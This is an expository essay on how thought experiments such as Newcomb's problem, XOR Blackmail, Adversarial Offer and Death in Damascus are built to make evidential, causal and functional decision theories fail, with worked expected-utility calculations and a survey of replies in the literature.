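# Why thought experiments are designed to make decision theories fail, and what their lack of realism means

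## What does a decision theory say, and what does a thought experiment test?

Decision theory is the study of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics. A particular decision theory is a general rule that picks out the rational option, given what the agent (the person or machine choosing) believes and wants. Philosophers defend several rival rules and argue about them largely through thought experiments, which are short invented cases where an agent faces a choice with unusual features. In the best-known case, a predictor has either put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of what the agent will do.

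The designer of a thought experiment declares certain facts to be true in it. These facts are called stipulations, and the agent in the case usually knows them. The designer chooses them so that some theory recommends an option that readers judge irrational. Philosophers call such a case a counterexample, and how much it weakens the theory depends on which claims the theory makes.

### Three rules for choosing

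The main rivals all tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10 to the walker, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, since carrying it is a nuisance. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the walker should take it.

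Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but in other decisions the act changes the odds, and the calculation has to allow for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly assumes that studying doesn't affect whether he passes. The average for each option should weight passing and failing by their probabilities if he takes that option.

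The theories differ over what this "if" means. One event can be good evidence for another without causing it: when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, a second head becomes a better bet, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has chosen an act, A, and asks how likely each state of the world, S, is on that supposition:

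EDT's value of A = the sum, over all S, of P(S | A) × utility(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the agent lists hypotheses, K, about how the things she cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what she does now. She gives each hypothesis a probability that stays the same whichever act she is considering:

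CDT's value of A = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × utility(A and K)

For the student, one K is that he will pass whatever he does, a second is that he will fail whatever he does, and a third is that he will pass only if he studies. Studying is worth the effort if he thinks the third is likely enough. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a slogan for each theory: EDT picks the action with the best "news value", and CDT picks the action with the best causal effect.

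An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or simulates it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. To follow FDT, the agent has to reason about what would be true if her procedure gave an answer that it does not give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory general account of how to do that.

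### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that has most divided these theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Before she chooses, a predictor has examined her and predicted her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. If it expected her to take both, it left the opaque box empty. She knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

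Behind this short story lie a good many stipulations. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out thirteen. The predictor belongs to the physical world and does not see into the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her thinking cannot influence what is in them. She cares only about the money, and only about this one round, which removes any motive to earn a reputation for taking one box. The payoffs are then these:

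| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, for those who take one box and those who take two alike. EDT weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

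EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin. For CDT the contents of the opaque box are a matter of past fact, which no choice made now can alter. Write p for the agent's probability that the million is there. It is the same p in both lines:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of p. This comparison doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so CDT recommends taking both boxes whether the predictor is right 60% of the time or 99%. FDT, like EDT, recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. The predictor bases its forecast on a model of the agent's decision procedure, so if that procedure outputs "one box", the predictor has probably filled that box.

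The case grips readers largely because both calculations look like common sense. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace this to two ways of drawing the table. If the columns show what the predictor expected, as above, taking two boxes pays more in each column, so decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates". But the columns can equally well show whether the predictor was right or wrong. Taking one box then pays $1 million if the predictor was right and nothing if it was wrong, while taking two pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither choice pays more in both columns. With a 90% chance that the predictor was right, taking one box seems the obvious choice.

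How good does the predictor have to be before the two theories disagree? Let R be its accuracy. EDT prefers one box when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor hardly better than a coin toss is enough. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, since what matters is the ratio between the two prizes: if the large prize were only ten times the small one, Neal points out, any accuracy above 0.55 would do. Nozick himself thought that the case needed a predictor who is almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts that people would behave that way. On the arithmetic, at any rate, EDT at 60% still values one box at $600,000 and two at $401,000.

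### Why ordinary choices do not settle the matter

The evidential and causal theories don't disagree in this way about the umbrella and the exam. Studying is evidence that the student will pass because it helps him to pass, so the evidential and causal calculations agree. The walker has already read the forecast, so her decision to take an umbrella gives her no further evidence about the weather. An onlooker could treat a street full of umbrellas as evidence of rain, even though umbrellas don't cause rain, but what counts in EDT is the evidence the act would give the walker herself.

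Yudkowsky and Soares state that EDT, CDT and FDT assign an act the same expected utility, and so agree in their recommendations, whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. Horwich (1985) had already argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot decide between the causal and evidential views, because both views give the same results in normal circumstances.

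A test therefore needs a case where the theories disagree, which requires an act that is a sign of something it does not cause. A reliable predictor can create such a case, and so can a common cause. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease, and Tom did not. The genes behind the disease also incline people towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but going into athletics would be some evidence that Tom is his father and that Joe will escape the disease. Simple versions of EDT can imply that Joe should give up the career he prefers for the sake of this good news. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father is.

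So Newcomb's problem counts against CDT, at least for people who would take one box, and Joe's problem counts against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case with the same structure as Joe's, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking in that case. Some defenders of EDT reply that a careful agent would already know her own inclinations, so the act would bring no further bad news. If this reply works, EDT and CDT agree about the case, and the designer needs a different one to distinguish them.

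The cases in the literature are strange partly because of this search. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls the problems on which EDT and CDT differ "exotic" and notes that they typically involve a highly accurate predictor. Decision theories can also be judged on evidence other than cases. After setting familiar decisions aside, Horwich argued against CDT on the grounds that it is more complex than EDT, has an arbitrary bias about time, and allows situations in which every available act is irrational.

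### What one bad answer proves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as the criteria that an agent's attitudes should satisfy "in any generic circumstances". The encyclopedia's *Causal Decision Theory* goes further and says that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not just realistic ones. A theory with that scope implies that the option it recommends is rational in every decision problem. A single problem in which the recommended option is irrational refutes this claim, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd, even though it is the only exception.

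A more modest claim is harder to refute. Schmidtz and Wright conclude from Newcomb's problem that calculating expected utility from conditional probabilities is a heuristic, a method that usually works well, and that no all-purpose procedure can replace it. Someone who holds that view can accept a bad answer in an odd case, but philosophers who defend EDT, CDT or FDT as the correct account of rational choice must find something wrong with the case.

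Defenders of a theory may argue that a thought experiment is incoherent, meaning that its stipulations cannot all be true together. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an agent could resolve to take both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she does not. Neal notes that any prediction about her will then be wrong. The case is therefore incoherent if it stipulates a predictor that is reliable about every possible agent.

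A thought experiment can be coherent and still fail to test what its designer intended. Neal finds this fault in a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour taking one box. A philosophy student faces Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000. But Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and the student has just heard her classmates scoff at a contestant who took one box. She can therefore work out before choosing that Cassandra will have expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, so the story does not distinguish the two theories. For the theories to conflict, the predictor must remain accurate given everything the agent knows, including what she knows about herself.

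The defender may instead say that the case lies outside the theory's scope. *Arguments about MEU* (MEU is "maximize expected utility") compares the scope of a decision theory to that of number theory, which doesn't cover fashion, and allows that some of what we loosely call choices may not be decisions in the relevant sense. The philosopher J. L. Mackie took a similar line on Newcomb's problem in 1977, when he held that there is no point in asking what the agent should do if her character already fixes what she will do. But every exclusion narrows the theory's claim. A defender who excludes exactly the cases where the theory does badly, without an independent reason, has in effect given up the claim that it covers every decision.

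The remaining reply is to deny that the recommendation is irrational. Most of the argument over Newcomb's problem concerns this reply, which involves a distinction between descriptive and normative theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) says that a descriptive theory explains the choices people are disposed to make, and a normative theory the choices they ought to make. An experimenter can refute a descriptive theory by observing people choose differently from what it predicts. The same observation proves little against a normative theory, since the people may be making a mistake. Newcomb's problem raises both kinds of question. The predictor needs to know what the agent will do, however foolish her reasons, while the agent is asking what it would be rational to do.

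Gruene-Yanoff (2011) argues in *Paradoxes of Rational Choice Theory* that invented cases can test a normative theory when controlled experiments cannot. A case prompts a judgement about what would be rational, and the theorist compares this judgement with the theory's assumptions and tries to reconcile them. The statistician Leonard Savage likewise told his readers in 1954 that anyone who provisionally accepts a normative theory "must conscientiously study situations in which the theory seems to lead him astray". In each situation, that person decides on reflection whether to keep the first impression or accept what the theory implies. If a conflicting judgement survives thorough deliberation, the theory has to change, a process Gruene-Yanoff calls "normative falsification".

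Theorists did not always agree that it was legitimate to test a decision theory against the choices people make. Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, reconstructs the dispute over Allais's paradox between the economist Maurice Allais and the defenders of expected utility. In the paradox, many people find it natural to choose between two pairs of gambles in a way that violates expected utility. On Guala's account, these choices were not enough by themselves to refute the theory, and the paradox came to count as refuting evidence only through a controversy over what a rational decision is and how one justifies a norm.

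A test can also turn out in the theory's favour, because some conclusions that look absurd are correct. Gruene-Yanoff borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, the character in *The Pirates of Penzance* who is twenty-one years old but has had only five birthdays because he was born on 29 February. Defenders of CDT see two-boxing the same way. They accept that it looks like throwing away a million dollars, but think it is right on reflection. Their opponents point out that two-boxers end up poorer. Sjölander complains that authors on both sides say that one theory got a case right or outperformed another without defining good performance.

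*How to not do decision theory backwards* objects more radically to letting intuitions about particular cases count directly for or against a theory, even as one consideration among several. People's intuitions differ, and a method that rests on them seems to imply that there is no fact of the matter about which theory is right. This is a serious worry about Newcomb's problem, where people's verdicts are so divided. But the arithmetic of the case still proves, whatever anyone's intuitions are, that an agent cannot always follow both dominance reasoning and EDT's formula. Someone who distrusts intuitions can still choose between the two on general grounds of the sort Horwich gives.

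### Feasibility, credibility and frequency

People often dismiss these cases as unrealistic, by which they can mean at least three different things. One is that the case isn't feasible, meaning that it couldn't happen. Even a coherent story can fail this test if it requires powers that nothing in the world has. Mackie denied that any conceivable situation meets the whole natural specification of Newcomb's problem, whereas Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could exist with present-day means.

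A case is credible if the agent could have reason to believe that she is in it. Schmidtz and Wright point out that although Nozick can stipulate that the choice has no influence on the opaque box, this is hard to believe, and a million dollars is a lot to stake on his word. They imagine the box on a distant stage, with noises coming from beneath it and a predictor who moonlights as a magician. An agent there might reasonably take one box because she suspects a trapdoor, and her choice would then be no evidence about whether CDT is correct. Credibility is separate from feasibility, because the agent can have good grounds to suspect a trick even when the predictor is genuine, and a skilful fraud can give her excellent evidence of a predictor that could not exist.

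Frequency is how often a case arises, and a scenario can be feasible and credible yet never occur. Neal expects that nobody will ever stage his own versions of Newcomb's problem, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. Rarity does not excuse the failure of a theory that claims to cover every possible decision, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a rule to live by. How often a case arises also depends on how broadly one defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realistic versions of Newcomb's problem as plentiful, because it counts any situation in which an inferior act goes together with a good state that the act does not promote, including some dealings between people who think alike. MacDermott and colleagues consider a narrower set of cases when they write that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracular predictors of their behaviour.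 They expect AI systems to meet both more often, since other agents can copy or inspect their code.

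## How is a case built so that a decision theory fails in it?

A decision theory reduces a choice to a calculation, and the calculation leaves things out. EDT's formula ignores whether an act causes a good outcome or is merely a sign of one, and CDT's ignores what the agent would learn about the world from her own choice. Designers begin with omissions like these. Roughly, they do four things:

1. Find a quantity that the theory's formula leaves out.
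2. Make the payoffs depend on that quantity.
3. Close the escape routes, so that an agent who follows the theory has no other way to avoid the bad result.
4. Adjust the numbers until the recommended option looks plainly bad.

XOR Blackmail, a short case against EDT, has all four ingredients. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains this rule. She can infer from paying that the house almost certainly has no termites, and from refusing that it almost certainly does. EDT therefore recommends paying, although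 paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

Nearly all of the homeowner's possible loss depends on something that her payment signals but does not cause, and EDT's formula does not distinguish between the two. The predictor has a reputation for honesty, so she can't avoid the problem by disbelieving the letter. A larger demand would make EDT's advice look worse. If the predictor is never wrong, EDT would still recommend paying $900,000.

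### Adversarial Offer

CDT gives the right answer about the termites, so a case against it has to be built differently. Newcomb's problem already exploits what CDT leaves out, but defenders of CDT can reply that an agent who takes both boxes still gets $1,000 and has made the best of a situation that the predictor fixed in advance. A designer cannot easily make her lose money by charging for entry, because she expects the opaque box to be empty and won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

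Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, set out to build a case where a follower of CDT hands over money that he could have kept by walking away. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 75%. The contents are then these:

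| Seller predicted that the buyer would take | Money in box 1 | Money in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Neither box | $3 | $3 |

Suppose the buyer follows CDT. Write p1, p2 and p0 for his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. The three add up to 1. Reading down the columns of the table gives:

P(money in box 1) = p2 + p0

P(money in box 2) = p1 + p0

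The sum of these two probabilities is p1 + p2 + 2 × p0, which equals 1 + p0 and so cannot be less than 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below one half. So the buyer must think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. After the price, CDT values that box at

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. Walking away is worth nothing, so CDT recommends a purchase.

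Now take the seller's point of view. Whichever box he buys, she predicted that purchase with probability 75% and left the box empty. The box contains $3 only in the remaining 25% of cases, so on average the buyer gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Both sums are arithmetically correct. CDT uses the buyer's probabilities before he takes his own choice into account, while the seller uses the probabilities given that choice. EDT uses the same probabilities as the seller, so it recommends keeping the dollar. Once the buyer has paid and seen which box he chose, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and has an expected value of 75 cents.

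The derivation is strong because it makes no assumption about what the buyer thinks the seller predicted. He may think she expected him to buy box 1, or have no idea what she expected. CDT recommends buying one of the boxes whatever he believes about the prediction, so a defender of CDT can't avoid the result by giving him more sensible beliefs.

### Choosing the numbers

The 75% and the $3 are convenient, but the trap works with much weaker predictors. Let the seller be right with probability 1/2 + e. A seller who guessed at random between the two boxes would be right half the time about someone who was bound to buy one, so e measures how much she improves on guessing. Let the prize be X dollars. CDT is sure to recommend a purchase if a 50% chance of the prize is worth more than the price:

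X / 2 > 1, so X > 2

The buyer loses on average if the chance he really gets is worth less than the price:

(1/2 − e) × X < 1, so X < 2 / (1 − 2e)

Any prize between $2 and $1 / e satisfies both conditions. At 75% accuracy, e is 0.25 and the prize can be anything between $2 and $4. At 55% accuracy, the upper limit falls to about $2.22. A seller with that accuracy could offer $2.10, and CDT would value at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price. The buyer would receive an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, and so lose an average of 5.5 cents.

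The closer the prize is to $2, the more the seller makes on each sale, but the smaller the buyer's expected gain according to CDT. With a prize of $3, that expected gain is at least 50 cents and the average loss is 25 cents, which makes the mistake easy to see. With 55% accuracy, both amounts are only pennies, but a seller with many customers could still make a living, and she wouldn't need to predict very well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention rock-paper-scissors, a game in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

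### Making the loss certain

Defenders of CDT can dispute an average loss, because EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate an expected payoff. A guaranteed loss would avoid that dispute. A perfect predictor would guarantee a loss in Adversarial Offer, but it would also make the seller less believable. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted to keep the 75% predictor and add another transaction instead.

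Oesterheld and Conitzer place the extra transaction before the sale. The buyer regrets his purchase afterwards, so the seller could instead wait and charge him a small fee to undo it. But the buyer knows all the rules of the game, so he can foresee that he would pay to reverse the purchase, and may therefore not buy a box in the first place.

In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes on Sunday, and plans to offer them to the buyer on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. The buyer knows that he follows CDT and will therefore buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which. On Monday he treats Tuesday's choice like any other event in the world, so he expects to lose $0.25, just as an onlooker would expect. CDT therefore recommends paying $0.20 to avoid that loss.

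The result is a Dutch book, a set of offers that leads the agent to a guaranteed loss by steps that he finds acceptable. He loses 20 cents whatever the seller predicted and the boxes contain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. He accepts Monday's offer because of the prospect of Tuesday's, which he never reaches. Only the use of CDT on Tuesday matters, since a buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

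The case can be changed so that a third party predicts what the buyer will do, fills the boxes and passes them to a seller who never looks inside. This addresses an objection some readers may raise, that the bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book knows no more than the customer, whereas the original seller has a forecast of the buyer's choice.

The timing of the opt-out case also rules out a defence of CDT that works in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's problem would pay, before the predictor examines him, to commit himself to taking one box. Without that commitment, he would take both boxes afterwards. He can justify the change because he has since lost the power to affect what the predictor puts in the box. In the opt-out case, the prediction is already in place before Monday's choice, and no comparable event separates Monday from Tuesday. The buyer's assessment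 changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

### Taking away the coin

The simplest protection against a predictor is to toss a coin. If the buyer in Adversarial Offer lets a fair coin choose the box, the seller can't predict the choice better than chance, and the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore stipulate that the buyer has no randomising device whose outcome the seller can't predict. Nozick had already blocked this strategy in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise, whether with a coin or by acting on the colour of the next thing she sees.

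Denying the buyer a coin may seem unfair, and Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what would happen if he had one. Standard CDT never strictly prefers to toss it, because the value of a fair toss between two boxes is the average of their values, which can't be higher than the value of the better box. At most the buyer is indifferent, and if he settles ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, he remains as exploitable as before. But a buyer who tosses a coin whenever he is indifferent would avoid being exploited, so Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a version of the case in which he can be exploited too.

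Copying Nozick's rule doesn't quite work. Suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. The buyer may suspect that she has predicted this and that both boxes are therefore empty. Under CDT, he should then keep his dollar. The original trap depended on his knowing that at least one box had money in it, which he no longer knows under the new rule.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is a seller who watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then *causes* the boxes to be empty. CDT takes causes into account, so it values a random purchase at about −$1, because the buyer would be paying $1 for an empty box. He therefore never tosses. He is left with the options he had in the original case, buys a box, and loses money on average. They see no reason why observing a toss should be less realistic than predicting a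 choice.

Defenders can also try to avoid the failure by amending the theory. One proposal requires a choice to be ratifiable, which means that it must still look best when the agent supposes he will make it. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem. In Adversarial Offer, no option passes. If the buyer supposes that he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he supposes that he will take neither, both boxes probably contain $3, so he ought to buy one. Choosing by an unpredictable coin flip would be ratifiable, but not if the seller leaves the boxes empty when she predicts that he will use a coin.

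Another amendment has the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the Dutch book, since refusing both offers is a better plan than paying to opt out. It doesn't help with the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one decision. It also has an odd consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. If her plan dates from her first decision, she takes one box, but she would take both if she had not had the peppermint decision to make before the scan.

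One amendment to CDT avoids the failure in Adversarial Offer. The buyer can use several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is. If he judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it, neither box is worth a dollar, so he buys neither. Under the same rule, he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Adversarial Offer is therefore a counterexample to standard CDT, but not to every theory that recommends two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, and call the imprecise version a substantial modification of CDT.

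### Death in Damascus, and a coin for sale

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed took the opposite approach, with a case in which the agent can pay to use a coin. He argued that causal decision theory (CDT) goes wrong here because it implies that the agent should not pay.

The case starts from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. In the version reproduced in an online note, *Death in Damascus*, a man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo by camel. Death finds him there the next day and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper took the story from a much older tradition and added an appointment book. Death makes his appointments from this book, which is made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if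 it names the city where he will be.

A man who knows this and follows CDT can't settle on a plan. Levinstein and Soares value his life at $1,000 and the trip to Aleppo at a cost of $1. Suppose he starts 90% confident that he will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as he becomes more inclined to flee, he has more reason to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better. On the philosopher James Joyce's account, he should keep revising his confidence until the two options are equally attractive, which happens when he is 50.05% confident of staying. He may then do either. If Death is a perfect predictor, the man dies whether he stays or flees, and fleeing also costs him $1.

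As a counterexample to CDT this is unfinished, because the man has no good option to miss. Ahmed's Dicing with Death supplies one. In the version that Levinstein and Soares give, travel is free but a coin costs $1. Death can predict whether the man will buy the coin but not how it will land. Without it the man is certain to die. With it he has a 50% chance of living. CDT nevertheless values the options like this:

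Stay in Damascus: $1,000 × P(Death in Aleppo)

Go to Aleppo: $1,000 × P(Death in Damascus)

Buy the coin: $500 − $1 = $499

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the values of staying and going add up to $1,000, and at least one is $500 or more. So CDT can't recommend the coin, whatever the man believes about where Death is. Nearly the same algebra forced the buyer to take a box in Adversarial Offer. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would refuse the coin.

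### Lu's defence of CDT

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the algebra but denies that buying the coin is the only rational choice. One argument is that the man has no reason to buy a coin because he can already randomise in his head for free. When CDT's deliberation leaves him evenly balanced between the two cities, something has to break the tie, and from his own point of view the outcome is random. Harper had written that such an agent reasons himself into becoming a chance device.

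Whether this is a good answer depends on what Death can predict. Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in a commentary also titled *Dicing with death*, worked through the combinations, counting survival as 10 and death as 0. On a first analysis, followers of the two theories do as follows on average:

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
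| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better in one of the four rows, the one Ahmed's case requires. In that row, Death can foresee how a perfectly undecided man will resolve his indecision, but not how a coin will land.

Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe this. If Death uses statistical models of the man's past behaviour, nobody has a record of earlier meetings with Death to fit them to, and an encounter of this sort is likely to upset old habits. If Death instead simulates the man's thinking, the simulation would reach the same even balance as the man and could go no further.

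The argument about simulation is the weaker of the two. It shows that the man can't foresee his own tie-break, but someone else could still foresee it. If the tie-break is a physical process with a definite outcome, a simulation detailed enough to include it would reproduce it. Levinstein and Soares allow for this with a "pseudo-random coin", a mental toss in which Death can detect a pattern but the man can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a buyer that is a deterministic computer program, which a seller with the source code can predict perfectly, however it settles its ties. Anyone who holds that CDT agents are always unpredictable has to conclude that no such program can follow CDT. Still, Lu has identified the most delicate stipulation in Ahmed's story, that the tie-break is predictable even though the coin is not.

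In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Benjamin Plommer objects on other grounds to rescuing CDT by letting deliberation end in a "mixed" decision. Plommer argues that in many of these unstable cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which describes a similar process of deliberation.

For readers who grant Death his powers, Lu has a further argument about where the intuition in favour of the coin comes from. In the first of two cases, you are taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties in his career by reading the kicker's face and muscles. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick at the last instant and leaves a small scar. You should use it, and CDT agrees, because pressing the button deprives the goalkeeper of the information he relies on. In the second case,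 a goalkeeper with the same record makes his prediction as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would leave you with the scar and no benefit. Death resembles the second goalkeeper because he wrote his appointment book long ago, but readers respond as if he were still watching.

This plausibly explains why some people favour the coin, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and the others about 1% of the time. By the reasoning that Levinstein and Soares apply to the coin, you should press the button. Lu anticipates the complaint that no goalkeeper could do this, and replies that Death's foresight is just as hard to believe. Lu also concedes that followers of CDT will do badly if the case is genuine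 and free randomising is impossible, but on this view they are just unlucky to face such a case.

Schwarz tests the intuition by changing what you lose if you toss the coin. Ahmed's fee is small, so refusing to pay it looks foolish. Suppose instead that you lose both arms if you toss. EDT still recommends tossing if life without arms is sufficiently better than death. But if you are fairly confident that you will toss, you have no particular reason to expect Death in one city over the other, so going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact. The verdict is now much less obvious, even though only the size of the loss has changed. So part of the original case's persuasive force came from the small fee.

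Schwarz is sympathetic to CDT but thinks the case raises a problem for it. In the troublesome row of the table, a man who remains undecided can be certain that Death will find him, so every definite option looks better than indecision. But as soon as he settles on a definite option, it looks worse than some alternative. CDT may therefore permit no choice, which Schwarz finds a little awkward. If CDT had to rank the unstable states of mind available to the man, the decision to toss the coin would rank highest.

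### Where designers look for trouble

Philosophers have no rule for deriving a case like Adversarial Offer, but they do have search habits, and Alan Hájek of the Australian National University has collected hundreds of them. The best known is to check extreme cases. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hájek explained that searching a large range of cases for a counterexample is hard, while checking the extremes is easier and often reveals problems. To challenge the thesis that every event has a cause, for instance, he would start with the first event, the Big Bang.

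Some extreme cases in decision theory involve unlimited prizes. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payoff (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected payoff is infinite. Anyone who follows the rule of maximising expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play. Hájek grants that the game isn't real but thinks that we can conceive of it and should test our theories against it. Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises a vast reward in return for a small payment, is another case of this kind.

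The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that lots of things stop working in extreme conditions. Hájek replied that this is why the heuristic is productive. We mostly encounter normal cases, so extreme ones don't come to mind unless we look for them.

A related heuristic is to check near-extreme cases, which are easier to believe and may cause the theory most of the same trouble. In Adversarial Offer, for example, a seller who predicted perfectly would take the buyer's dollar every time. A seller who predicts with 75% accuracy, or even 55%, still makes a profit on average, and she can't be dismissed as supernatural.

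*A Taxonomy of “Philosophy Moves” (updated)*, from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists self-reference among Hájek's other techniques. This means applying a thesis to itself, or to a case that involves it. For example, one theory of probability identifies your degree of belief in a claim with the price at which you would buy or sell a bet on it. Hájek applies this theory to the claim that you will make no bets today. You may be confident that the claim is true, but a bet can't measure that confidence. Death in Damascus creates a similar problem for CDT. The theory uses the man's beliefs about where Death is to recommend a city, but the recommendation changes those beliefs.

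A reader of the Daily Nous list asked whether moves such as checking extreme cases are good or just tend to convince other philosophers. Kenny Easwaran answered that you don't need to know a move is good before you try it, only that it often turns up something interesting. The list also includes trial and error, which means running through test cases until one meets your needs, and a computer might take over that job. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper describes some of their trials. One included a fee for reversing a purchase, which a well-informed buyer would expect. Another left the boxes empty for buyers predicted to toss a coin, which could scare them away.

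## Who is the adversary, the author of the case or someone in it?

A decision theory can fail even when nobody in the story is trying to harm the agent. Newcomb's predictor gives a million dollars to nearly everyone who takes one box, yet that case has caused CDT at least as much trouble as cases with an adversary, such as the seller in Adversarial Offer who profits from her customer's reasoning, or Death in Death in Damascus.

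The designer knows the theory and chooses the facts and payoffs with its formula in mind, and the agent makes the choice. There is usually also a character, such as the predictor, the seller or Death, whose actions determine what the agent gets from each option. This character may know a great deal about the agent and nothing about decision theory. In Adversarial Offer, Oesterheld and Conitzer chose the numbers that trap the buyer, and the seller only has to guess which box the buyer will take. Some cases have no such character. Joe, for example, fears that he has inherited his father's disease, and his genes determine whether he has.

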